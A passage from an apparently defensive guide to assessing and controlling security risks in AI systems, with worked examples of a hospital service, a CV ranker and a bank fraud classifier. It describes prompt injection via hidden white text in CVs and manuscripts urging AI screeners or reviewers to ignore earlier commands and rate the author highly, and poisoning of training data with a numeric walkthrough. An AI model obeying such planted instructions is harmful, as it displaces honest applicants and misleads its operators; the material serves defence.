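The five actions do not show which measure to try first. The companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, has a hierarchy for that. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, describes its three levels:

1. Inherently safe design
2. Protective measures
3. User information and training

VDE adds that Article 9 of the AI Act sets no such order. That slightly understates the Article, which reserves mitigation measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, but the draft states the order more clearly.

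The hierarchy sorts measures by how they work, while the five actions sort them by when and why they are used, so the same kind of action can appear at all three levels. To prevent data poisoning, the hospital could refuse to train on corrections from outside clinics, which is a design choice. It could accept the corrections and check each one, which is a protective measure. Or it could ask the clinics to send only corrections they have verified, which is user information. These options are in order of preference, unless the corrections improve diagnoses so much that refusing them would harm patients.

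User information is especially weak against a deliberate attack. Telling clinics to look out for instructions in letters helps little if the attacker wrote them in white text on a white background. A warning can still support the other levels, for example by including whom clinic staff should call when a reply seems odd.

The contents list that DIN publishes for prEN 18228 puts the hierarchy first, then the implementation and verification of measures, then the evaluation of residual risk. The control, evidence and residual risk entries in the hospital's record follow the same order.

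### From threats to controls in the OWASP AI Exchange

A team needs to know which controls exist before it can use the hierarchy to choose between them. The OWASP AI Exchange lists some controls under the threat they address and others under the wider category to which the threat belongs, while general controls such as staff training apply to every threat. A one-page overview, which OWASP calls a periodic table, arranges the threats by asset, impact and point of attack and lists the controls for each.

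A control on the list may still be unavailable or pointless in a particular system. The guide explains when a control applies, and the team has to compare that with its own circumstances:

| Threat at the hospital | Control | When the hospital can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor in a model from outside | Treating the model after training to weaken the backdoor | Only with access to the weights and the necessary expertise, so possibly for the guideline search model but not for the supplier's language model |
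| Model inversion | Hiding the exact confidence scores | Only if the clinics can do without them |
| Instructions hidden in a letter | Giving the model as few permissions as possible | Always, because the hospital sets the permissions itself |
| Leak of patients' details from requests | Sending less data | Wherever the reply does not depend on the detail |

Some prompt injections will succeed despite training and filters, so the team should include at least one control that limits the damage. OWASP also advises enforcing access rules in the software around the model. An instruction in the system prompt such as "never show one clinic's patients to another" is a poor control, because prompt injection works by making the model ignore its instructions.

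OWASP suggests starting with the highest risks and with controls that are cheap and quick. It warns that many controls are expensive, and that controls that change the training process can have unintended effects on the model. A team should therefore try permissions, data minimisation and query limits before adding noise to training data.

#### Setting the strength of a control

Once a control is on the list, the team has to decide how strict to make it. OWASP advises basing its strength on the level of risk. For example, if a group of attackers would benefit substantially from poisoning the training data, that data needs a high level of protection.

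Many controls have a setting for this, such as the amount of noise or a filter's threshold. Suppose the hospital's filter checks 1,000 letters a month for planted instructions, and staff need five minutes to review each letter it stops.

| Setting | Planted instructions caught in tests | Ordinary letters stopped by mistake | Extra work per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
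| Strict | 97% | 80 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The strict setting takes five more hours a month and cuts the share of planted instructions that get through from 10% to 3%. That is worth the extra time if one of them could injure a patient. A travel agency that uses the same filter on holiday reviews might reasonably choose the lenient setting. The guide recommends tuning such settings in a simulation first, then adjusting them based on live use.

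### Dividing the work with a supplier

The hospital cannot apply every control itself, because a supplier trained and runs the language model. OWASP's contributors recommend a responsibility matrix, a table that assigns each duty to one party or both. For the language model, it might contain these rows:

| Risk | Supplier's duty | Hospital's duty | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | Protect the training data and the weights | Choose a trustworthy supplier and run its own tests | Who can change the model, and how the supplier checks outside data |
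| Instructions hidden in a letter | Train the model to resist them | Limit what a reply can set in motion | Success rates, with the number of attempts and the protections in use |
| Leak of patients' details | Protect requests and delete them on time | Remove names before sending a request | Logging terms, retention period and audit reports |
| A new model version that behaves differently | Give notice and early access | Test the version before switching | Version history and test results |

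The customer is still responsible for everything it builds around the model, including output handling and monitoring, and remains accountable for the controls it has delegated. OWASP advises turning any control the customer cannot implement into a requirement for the supplier, then verifying the evidence. For example, a contract could require the supplier to delete requests after 30 days, and the evidence could be an independent audit that looked for older requests and found none.

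ETSI places matching duties on suppliers. Developers have to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, so that operators can include those threats in their own threat modelling, and have to publish digital fingerprints of any model components they hand over. They should also share test findings and help operators evaluate model changes. Operators have to carry out due diligence on outside providers and re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. A hospital can quote these provisions in a tender even if the supplier has never claimed to follow the standard.

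There is little agreement about who should do what during an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI.) Until someone does that work, the contract should specify who can suspend the service at night, who preserves the logs and who tells the patients.

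#### When the supplier does not answer

OWASP acknowledges that model providers are seldom open about their security. If the hospital asks who can read its requests and gets only a link to a brochure, it has three options:

- **Accept:** The person who may accept harm to patients has to decide, and the record should show that the supplier gave no answer. "The supplier is responsible" is not evidence of a control.
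- **Add protection:** The hospital could replace names and dates of birth with codes before a request leaves the building. It could also run a smaller language model itself. OWASP considers this the safest option for data that a customer cannot risk sending out, although the smaller model will usually be less capable.
- **Avoid:** The hospital could choose another supplier, or do without the language model and show clinics the suggested diagnosis beside the guideline passage.

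ETSI makes accepting the risk harder. An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify that choice in writing, for example by explaining that no other supplier exists. It also has to assess the risk, add controls that reduce it and share the documentation with users. Unanswered questions therefore create more work for the hospital, which is a good reason to ask them before signing the contract.

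### A baseline for every system

So far the hospital has chosen controls to address risks in its own system. The alternative is a baseline, a set of controls that an organisation applies to every AI system without first checking which attacks are relevant.

The ETSI document, whose number is EN 304 223, is the European example. ETSI published it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. It is a full European Standard, but not a harmonised one under the AI Act, so it gives no presumption of conformity. It contains 13 principles, arranged in five phases from design to end of life, and most name the groups that are mainly responsible. Among the duties are these:

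- train staff in AI security, with content suited to their roles
- keep an inventory of assets and of the connections between them
- separate the development environment from other systems
- publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities
- write and test a plan for incidents and a plan for recovery
- test every system before release
- log the actions of the system and its users
- delete data and configuration details securely when a system closes

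Hardly anything on this list depends on whether a model sorts CVs or diagnoses patients, which is the main argument for a baseline. If a team wrongly dismisses a threat, it still has its logs and recovery plan, so it may notice the attack and recover from it. A baseline is also easy to audit, since an auditor can check whether a plan exists without judging how likely an attack is. An organisation with 40 systems can also use the baseline to compare them.

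A baseline can have gaps of its own. ETSI's standard says developers and operators should support "affected entities" during an incident, and defines these as those "not directly affected by AI systems". Read literally, the definition excludes the hospital's patients, who do not use the service but are directly affected by its advice. This is probably a drafting error, but an auditor working through the standard line by line might never ask about the patients.

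Selecting controls by context lets engineers put their effort into stopping dangerous attacks rather than harmless ones. Dimitri van Zantvliet, director of cybersecurity at Dutch Railways, praises the approach on the OWASP AI Exchange for not burdening engineers with "irrelevant checklists". If every system had to use a training method that hides individual records, the company with a model trained on statutes would pay for it and perhaps lose accuracy, without protecting anyone.

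However, the selection can be no better than the context record behind it, and every later document will repeat an error made there.

#### Combining the two

If applying a control takes less effort than showing that a system does not need it, the organisation should apply it everywhere. For example, setting a spending limit on a language model takes ten minutes, while a meeting about whether resource exhaustion is a relevant threat takes an hour. The organisation should apply a control that is expensive, or that makes the model less useful, only where the risk justifies it. In its record, the hospital can label the controls it applies everywhere "baseline" instead of listing a risk, so that nobody thinks they were left there by mistake.

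EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and operators are to choose controls for the risks they find based on cost and their tolerance for risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US banks, takes a similar approach in its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework covers general subjects such as governance, testing and audit, then provides illustrative controls and a method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers.

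### NIST's control overlays and Cyber AI Profile

NIST combines the two more systematically, though its work is unfinished. Its catalogue SP 800-53 contains security controls for all kinds of information systems, and a companion document sets out baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular situation. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which covers models that forecast or classify. The overlay is meant for organisations that already apply the moderate baseline, and it adds what the AI requires.

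NIST first matches attacks from its own taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, then marks the controls that the baseline already includes, and finally tailors the result to a use case. The outline has two use cases: a model that predicts machine failures from a company's own sensor data, and one that screens job applicants' CVs, which come from the public. Each case covers both a model on the organisation's premises and one in a supplier's cloud.

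The outline covers 11 controls in detail and lists nearly 50 more as candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, and the overlay mainly explains how they apply to AI. Least privilege, for example, extends to giving each training process and monitoring agent its own identity. The other six are additions to the baseline, including one against data theft through a system's boundary. How often to test that control may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

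Every detailed entry names the life-cycle stages and attacks it relates to, so a reader can trace a control back to a threat. The link to the use cases is much weaker so far. None of the 11 entries mentions machine failures or CVs, and the guidance is the same for both use cases. An organisation that screens CVs still has to work out for itself that applicants control the input, the most important fact for choosing its controls.

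NIST planned to publish a full draft of this overlay by the end of June 2026, but the January outline is still the newest document on its project page, which was updated on 20 October 2026. NIST also plans volumes on generative AI, AI agents and AI developers, and intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The attack taxonomy that the overlay draws on is also changing. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft with a separate index of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. The outline refers to the 2025 edition, so a team that copies attack IDs into its record should note which edition they come from.

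The Cyber AI Profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile, is more general than the overlays. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes outcomes an organisation should reach, while the overlays describe controls for reaching them. The preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues appeared on 16 December 2025 and has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first directly concerns the hospital's question.

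Participants at a January 2026 workshop called for a consistent taxonomy, offered ideas for more specific risk-based guidance and suggested use cases to make the Profile easier to apply, according to NIST's report. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, but its project page still listed no second draft in mid-November.

A team that needs a record now can use the format of the overlay entries. For each control, the team can note whether the baseline already includes it, which stage of the life cycle it covers and which attack it addresses. This takes little extra work and will make the hospital's record easier to compare with the final overlays.

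## Checking the result and repeating the work when circumstances change

Somebody who did not carry out the assessment should check it before the organisation relies on it, preferably starting with the list of excluded threats. Wrongly excluding a threat is more serious than wrongly including one, which only wastes a few hours of the hospital's time on estimating a risk that does not exist. When a threat is wrongly excluded, nobody estimates the risk or chooses a control, and the mistake may go unnoticed until an attack succeeds.

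### Four checks on every excluded threat

The reviewer takes each excluded threat and asks four questions, in this order:

1. Does the exclusion rest on a stated fact about the system?
2. Is that fact still true?
3. Who verified it, and how?
4. Could a single change of configuration make it false?

Many exclusions fail the first check. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 96 threat models of the same online service, which produces invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 of the models and security experts wrote five. They all used STRIDE, a Microsoft method that covers six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analysts made 640 assumptions, mostly to exclude threats.

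However, only 25% of the students' assumptions and 37% of the experts' included both a fact and its consequence for the threats. Most included only the fact, such as "passwords are encrypted", so a reader could not tell which threats the analyst had dropped because of it. A few included only the conclusion, for example that repudiation by the print service "poses no threat". A reviewer needs both parts. Van Landuyt and Joosen point out that if the fact later turns out to be wrong, the team has to reconsider every threat it excluded on that basis.

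For the second check, the reviewer should look at the running system, for example by trying to attach an image to a question, rather than rely on design documents, which may be out of date. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security practitioners at seven large organisations for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, and one said that the documentation they received was "almost never up-to-date". Some assumptions are wrong from the start. Van Landuyt and Joosen found that 23 of the 91 students had made at least one implausible assumption. One was that delivery status reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although they reveal who has received and read a document.

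The third check is how strong the evidence is. A dated test by someone outside the project is more reliable than a developer's recollection. For each assumption, Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known book on threat modelling, recommends recording the impact if it is wrong, whom to ask about it and who is following it up. Assumptions about other companies need particular care, because the team usually cannot test them and has to rely on contracts or audit reports.

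The fourth check identifies exclusions that are correct but could easily stop being so. For example, a risk may have been excluded because the service accepts no images, when that depends on one setting an administrator can quickly change. The reviewer should find out who can change it and whether that person knows to tell the security team. The hospital could also make the software in front of the model reject image files, so that changing the setting alone would not let images through.

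The reviewer's notes might look like this:

| Excluded threat | Stated fact | Still true? | Who verified it | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with an altered image | The service accepts only text | Yes | A tester tried to upload an image on 10 November | One setting |
| Theft of the guideline search model | Anyone can download the model | Yes | An engineer compared the file with the public one | Further training on the hospital's own records |
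| A clinic extracts the system prompt | The prompt contains no secret | No, a developer added a password in October | Nobody since launch | One edit, which has already happened |
| Tampering with the live language model | None, only "the supplier is responsible" | Nothing to check | Nobody | Unknown |

The first two exclusions can stand. The hospital has to reopen the third and ask the supplier for evidence on the fourth.

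### How many threats an assessment misses

The four checks cover only threats that somebody thought of, and people who model threats can miss many. In Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, 57 master's students in 14 teams applied STRIDE to a news publisher's system over three successive years. Security experts then compared the students' results with the threats in the STRIDE catalogue that applied to the system.

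| | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable threats that the teams missed | 64% | 69% |
| Reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |

The results were also inconsistent. Three teams that analysed the same part of the system found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more of them, so a reviewer should perhaps be wary of a team that found the assessment easy.

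The percentages show that a long and tidy list of threats can be far from complete. They come from students analysing conventional software, so they do not predict how many threats a professional team would miss in an AI system.

More diagrams may not help the reviewer much. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students a list of real and invented threats. Some students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. Adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well students judged the threats, although they considered it useful.

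The hospital can estimate how many threats it has missed by having a second team analyse one component without seeing the first team's list. Suppose the first team found 20 threats and the second found 15, with ten on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's threats. If it also found two-thirds of all threats to the component, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same hard-to-spot threats.

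### Threat modelling by language models

A language model could provide the second list with little effort, but results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts. The tools performed relatively poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts find. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a similar weakness in three models tested on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found some plausible threats beyond those 745, but their results lacked the depth and reliability of expert threat models.

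Larger models do not necessarily solve this. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on classifying threats to 5G networks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. In earlier work at Carleton University, the most accurate of five models reached 72% accuracy on a similar task.

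The most favourable result comes from *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026), which used two deliberately vulnerable applications with 70 known vulnerabilities between them. The researchers' own tool, based on GPT-5, identified threats corresponding to 65 of the 70, compared with 39 for Microsoft's conventional tool. Ten of the vulnerabilities were in an AI customer support function. The GPT-5 tool covered all ten in its best configurations, and Microsoft's tool covered none.

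Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, and GPT-5 might have seen the applications during training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. The best result for the larger application came from combining two runs, which together covered 58 of 63 vulnerabilities but separately covered 54 and 52. A team that uses a language model should therefore run it more than once.

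Newer models are now available and may do considerably better, but *ThreatForest* (2026) warns that language models can invent threats that do not apply, and that a model judging another model's output can miss the same problems. The hospital can use a model's list to look for threats it has missed, since a person can usually discard an invented threat in a few minutes. It should not let the model exclude threats unless a person has checked the reasons.

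Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many relevant threats a team misses when it uses an AI-specific procedure, whether that is the OWASP AI Exchange's written questions, its Threat Advisor chatbot or the procedure in prEN 18282. The closest evidence comes from the ten AI vulnerabilities in the test by Adamov and colleagues, and from the trial in which von der Assen and colleagues asked participants to recreate an expert threat model with ThreatFinderAI. A provider that follows these procedures therefore cannot claim to know what share of the relevant threats its assessment has found.

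### Events that reopen the assessment

An assessment that was right at launch can become wrong when the system or its surroundings change. The team rarely has to start again, because each event affects particular answers:

| Event | Earlier answer to revisit | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How easily attacks succeed, and all test results for the old version | The new language model follows a planted instruction that the old one ignored |
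| New data source | Where the data comes from, who can change it, and the asset inventory | The hospital adds guidelines from an outside medical society, whose staff can edit them |
| New tool or permission | What the output can set in motion, and whether data can leave | The service gains the ability to send email |
| New user group | Who can supply input, what they could gain, and who sees the output | Patients get direct access, so no doctor sees the reply first |
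| Supplier's change of terms | What the supplier logs, how long it keeps the data, and who can read it | The supplier keeps requests for a year instead of 30 days |
| Published attack | The grade of evidence, the skill an attacker needs, and any exclusion based on the attack being impossible | Someone releases a free tool for model inversion |
| Incident | Likelihood, and whether the controls work | A false passage gets past both pharmacists |

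A new tool or permission is the most urgent of these because it can turn a harmless weakness into a serious one as soon as an engineer enables it, so the team should review it before launch. After an incident, the team should also review every other risk that depends on the control that failed.

When an attack is published, an organisation with 40 systems has to find out quickly which of them it affects. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes a way to automate this. The team records what an attacker could do to each asset, such as add training records or read the model's weights. It also breaks each known attack down into the capabilities it requires, and software matches the two. When a new attack appears, the team adds its requirements and the software checks them against the recorded facts. The answer will be wrong if those facts are out of date.

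The clause on verification and testing in CEN/CLC/JTC 21's prEN 18282 has less than a page under the heading "Life cycle triggers". Its position suggests that it covers when to repeat tests, but the heading does not specify which events count. An informative annex has a heading on continuous improvement and the evolution of threats. A provider's own triggers should also include events that raise the risk without creating anything new to test, such as a supplier starting to keep requests for longer.

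### When a supplier keeps updating its model

A supplier may update its language model more often than a customer can repeat an assessment. Suppose the hospital's supplier releases nine versions a year and a full reassessment takes ten working days. Reassessing every version would take 90 working days a year, and the hospital would probably stop doing it.

A shorter check is more realistic. The hospital first reads the release notes for new abilities, such as accepting images or browsing the web, and treats each as a new tool. It then repeats a fixed set of security tests and compares the results with those for the old version. If this takes half a day per version, and two of the nine versions need three more days each, the total is 10.5 days a year.

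The hospital has to decide in advance which result would trigger the extra work. In its earlier test, six of 200 planted instructions changed the advice. If 12 of 200 change it in the new version, the model may have become worse. But if both versions had a true rate of 4.5%, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance in nearly one comparison in five. More tests would help settle the question. Meanwhile, the hospital can keep using the old version if the supplier allows it.

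Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, so they can test the next one before switching. If the supplier can change the model without changing its name, the hospital should run the short check regularly, perhaps every week. OWASP lists version history and rollback procedures among the materials for operating and changing an AI system. With a hosted model, the hospital can only roll back if the supplier still offers the earlier version, so the contract should cover access to earlier versions.

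### Reviews by date and reviews by event

The practitioners Verreydt and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and 2023 overwhelmingly agreed that threat models need periodic reassessment, but threat modelling remained mostly a one-time activity. None of the seven organisations had an automatic trigger for reassessment when software changed, and security teams were often still working through a backlog of live systems.

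Reviews on fixed dates can leave a mistake in place for a long time. If changes are equally likely at any point in the year, they go unnoticed for an average of six months with annual reviews and about six weeks with quarterly reviews. A review triggered by an event can happen before the change goes live, but only if someone reports the event.

Some changes happen without an obvious event to trigger a review. The number of clinics might grow from 12 to 90 over two years, or insurers might gradually begin to rely on the suggested diagnoses. A contractor's temporary account might stay open after it should have been closed. The hospital therefore needs scheduled reviews as well as those triggered by events. A quarterly review would suit its service, while a tool that can do little harm might need only an annual one. At each scheduled review, the reviewer repeats the four checks, compares the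 drawing with the running system and looks for temporary arrangements that should have ended.

The simplest way to trigger an event review is to add a question to a form that people already use, such as a question on the change request form about whether the change adds a model, data source, tool, permission or user group. The person who manages the supplier's contract can report new terms, and the security team can watch for published attacks. The form should stay short. One practitioner told Verreydt and colleagues that when threat modelling becomes a compliance requirement, people "will just not write stuff down anymore".

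### Documenting each review

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation up to date. The headings in prEN 18282 for documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks all fall within two pages, so the requirements are probably brief. The headings do not show how much detail the provider must give or how often it must update the documents.

The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's companion draft, prEN 18228, describes risk management as a continuous process with "regular systematic review and updating". The draft has headings for a risk management file and a risk management review. Its clause on activities before and after a system reaches the market has headings for collecting information, reviewing it and deciding what action to take. A provider can keep one set of security records and refer to it from the risk management file, to avoid maintaining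 two versions that may diverge.

Each review entry should include the date, the reviewer, the event that prompted the review, the versions in use and the answers that changed. If nothing changed, the reviewer should list what they checked, because the next reviewer can't compare "reviewed, no change" with the system. The hospital should also keep earlier versions of its assessment. If an attack succeeds in March, investigators will want to know what the hospital knew when it accepted the risk in November, and they won't be able to find out from a record that staff have since overwritten.

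## Two systems worked through from context to decision

Suppose an employer uses a CV ranker to sort job applications, and a bank uses a fraud classifier to stop suspicious card payments. Both systems are invented for illustration, and so are all figures except those attributed to a named source.

### What the two systems do

The employer receives 20,000 CVs a year for 400 vacancies, or about 50 for each. Applicants upload a PDF through a web form. Software extracts the text and sends it, one CV at a time, to a supplier's language model, along with the job description and scoring instructions. The model returns a score and a short summary, which a recruiter sees as plain text. The recruiter invites people from the ten highest-scoring CVs for each vacancy. The model has no tools, and the system can send nothing out except the request to the supplier.

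The bank trains its classifier every month on its own card payments. A payment counts as fraudulent in the training data if the customer disputed it. The model scores each payment by its amount, time, shop and location, and the bank blocks payments with high scores. Everything runs on the bank's own servers.

### How the AI Act classifies them

The CV ranker is a high-risk system because *Annex III* of the EU AI Act covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". It is still high-risk if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot exempt a system just by adding human involvement, and it is enough that the system appreciably influences the decision. A tool that only converted CVs to another file format might be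 exempt. The employer built the ranker for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer. Article 15(5) will apply to the ranker from December 2027.

The fraud classifier is not high-risk as long as it only assesses payments. The nearest entry in Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The classifier doesn't need the exception, because it doesn't assess whether anyone can repay a loan. The exception would matter if the bank also used the classifier to find forged payslips in loan applications. The Commission reads the exception as requiring fraud detection to be the main intended use, but still allowing the bank to use the results in its credit assessment.

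In describing the exception, the EU AI Act's *Recital 58* mentions only fraud-detection systems "provided for by Union law", a condition that does not appear in the annex. The Commission also excludes money-laundering checks from the exception. These checks are normally not high-risk anyway, but a system intended for both these checks and credit scoring may be. The bank should therefore record the classifier's purpose and check again whether it is high-risk if the lending department wants to use its scores.

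The legal category doesn't measure cybersecurity risk. An attack on the classifier could cost the bank far more than an attack on the ranker would cost the employer, so the bank has good reason to follow the same steps voluntarily.

### Which attacks are relevant

| Attack | CV ranker | Fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | No. Only recruiters can type into the system, and they can overrule its scores anyway | No. The model reads numbers and categories and cannot follow instructions |
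| Indirect prompt injection | Yes. Applicants write the CVs that the model reads | No. The model cannot follow instructions |
| Evasion | Yes. Applicants can hide invented skills in a CV | Yes. Criminals choose the amount, time and shop, and stand to gain money |
| Poisoned training data | No. The employer trains no model | Yes. Criminals' own payments become training data |
| Poisoned model from a supplier | Yes. A supplier trained the model | No. The bank trained the model from scratch |
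| Tampering with the live model | Yes, but the supplier has to prevent it | Yes. Some of the bank's staff can change the model |
| Manipulation of data the system adds | Yes. Staff can edit the scoring instructions | No. The system adds nothing to the payment data |
| Reconstructing training data from the model's answers | No. The employer supplied no training data | No. Outsiders learn only whether their own payment went through |
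| Theft of training data from the developers | No. The employer has no training data | Yes. The bank's engineers work with real payments |
| Model theft | No. Anyone can open an account with the supplier | Yes. Criminals could practise on a copy |
| Input leak | Yes. The supplier receives the CVs in clear text | Yes. Payment data is sensitive even inside the bank |
| Data theft through hidden instructions | No. Each request contains one CV, and nothing can reach the attacker | No. The model cannot follow instructions |
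| Malicious code in the output | No. The recruiter's screen shows only plain text | No. The output is a number |
| Resource exhaustion | Yes. Anyone can upload CVs | Yes. A flood of payments could delay the checks |

Several of these answers depend on details that could easily change. For example, if the bank extended its checks to transfers and had a language model read the messages that senders often include, criminals could put instructions for the model in those messages.

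Poisoning is a realistic threat to the bank because criminals can add training data without breaking in. Suppose 50 payments in the training data fit an unusual pattern, such as several gift cards bought at three in the morning, and customers disputed 45 of them. The model learns that 90% of such payments are fraudulent. A criminal then makes 300 similar purchases with their own cards and disputes none. The share of fraud in the pattern falls to 45 out of 350, or 13%, and the model may approve the next such purchase made with a stolen card. If the bank trains on ten million payments, a check of the overall statistics would probably miss those 300. The bank could limit how much any one customer contributes to a pattern, or leave new accounts out of the training data for a few months.

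### Who is harmed by hidden text in a CV

The employer examines indirect prompt injection in more detail. An applicant could add white text on a white background that tells the model to give the CV the highest score. The recruiter wouldn't see it, but the software would extract it from the PDF with everything else.

The main victims are other applicants. If the hidden text moves a CV into the top ten, another applicant drops to eleventh place, gets no interview and never learns why. The employer loses perhaps €100 for an hour spent interviewing an unsuitable candidate. Sixty such interviews a year would cost €6,000, so an employer that counted only its own losses would not spend €10,000 a year on controls.

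The employer therefore bases its acceptance criterion on the number of people harmed. Before the assessment, it decides to accept at most 20 CVs a year reaching a top ten only because of hidden text. That is one in every 1,000 applications, but it could affect one vacancy in 20. The head of recruitment benefits from the time the ranker saves, so a board member makes the decision instead, after consulting staff representatives who can speak for applicants.

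Controls can harm applicants too. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Tianlong Chen, who worked on a large study of hidden text, notes that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained any. The employer therefore adds another criterion, that it will not reject anyone merely because a detector has flagged their CV.

### Hidden text in real CVs and academic papers

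Recruiters have found such text in real applications. Srivastava (2026), in *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, describes an application for a legal and compliance job at the captioning company InnoCaption. The application contained about 1,500 characters of white text with instructions for AI systems to ignore earlier commands and rate the applicant as highly qualified. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that another applicant received five interview invitations within days of uploading a CV with a hidden prompt. Nobody knows whether the prompt helped, and at least one recruiter rejected the applicant after finding it.

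The best evidence of how common this is comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They flagged 2,030 of 196,682 CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening. More than 90% of these contained no instructions, only hidden lists of skills, work experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Some of these CVs dated from 2019, so applicants were already trying to deceive keyword searches before employers used language models for screening. Direct instructions made up 4.3% of the cases in one dataset and 9.5% in the other.

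If the employer counted only hidden instructions, it would expect about 9 to 19 such CVs a year instead of 200. But hidden skills can push an honest applicant out of the top ten just as well, so the employer counts both. The table of attacks lists hidden skills under evasion and hidden instructions under indirect prompt injection, but the harm and most of the controls are the same.

The 1% figure is less certain than the size of the study suggests. The researchers estimate that about one in seven flags from their main detector was a false alarm. They found no hidden text in 100 CVs that neither of their two detectors had flagged, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate of up to 3% among such CVs. The Independent reports a higher figure from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, which detected hidden text in about 10% of the CVs scanned with its new AI system, though the rate across all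 CVs was probably in single digits.

It is also unclear whether the practice is spreading. Kingery reports that the number of CVs with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of CVs with hidden text fell slightly over roughly the same period, so the increase must come from a larger volume of CVs. The share is more useful for the employer's estimate, because the employer knows how many CVs it receives.

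Researchers have used the same trick on reviewers of their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with hidden instructions for AI reviewers, ranging from simple requests for a positive review to detailed evaluation frameworks. The instructions consistently favoured the authors, which makes it hard to believe one defence of the practice, that they were traps to expose reviewers who improperly used AI.

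### Estimating how many attempts succeed

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decisions, so the employer needs other evidence on that point. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models ranked groups of ten CVs for an IT support job. The researchers added either a sentence of praise or an instruction to rate the candidate above all others, and counted any rise in rank as a success.

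The success rate ranged from about 7% to 93%, depending on the model, the wording and the other candidates. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, the sentence of praise succeeded 86% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 but 7% with GPT-4o-mini. The instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's rate to 60%. Less experienced candidates sometimes overtook more experienced ones. The advantage disappeared when most applicants used the trick, but the employer can't count on that when only 1% to 3% of applicants use it.

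*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested attacks on CV screening with nine models. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. In one set of results, attacks succeeded in 29% to 38% of cases, depending on where the attack text appeared in the CV. Defensive instructions in the prompt reduced this to between 21% and 26%.

The employer runs its own test and finds that 30% of attempts move a CV into the top ten. This is a stricter measure than any rise in rank. It is also more useful here, because a CV that rises from 40th to 30th place costs nobody an interview. The employer can now calculate the risk without controls:

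20,000 CVs × 1% with hidden text × 30% that succeed = 60 manipulated rankings a year

That is three times the limit, so the employer has to add controls or give up the ranker.

### Choosing controls and testing them

A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss most of the hidden text. Zhang and colleagues tried three general prompt injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two detectors found only 7% and 5% of these 100 CVs. The third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. A hidden list of programming languages looks like any other part of a CV, so a detector has to check whether a person could see the text.

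The employer introduces four controls:

- **Reading the visible page:** Software turns each page into an image and extracts the text from that, so the model no longer receives white text.
- **Comparing the two versions:** Software compares the visible text with the text stored in the PDF and shows the recruiter any differences.
- **Scoring fixed fields:** The model only extracts facts such as qualifications and years of experience. Ordinary software calculates the score, so an instruction to give the CV full marks has much less effect.
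- **Checking the top ten:** The recruiter opens each original CV and looks for evidence of the claimed skills before inviting anyone.

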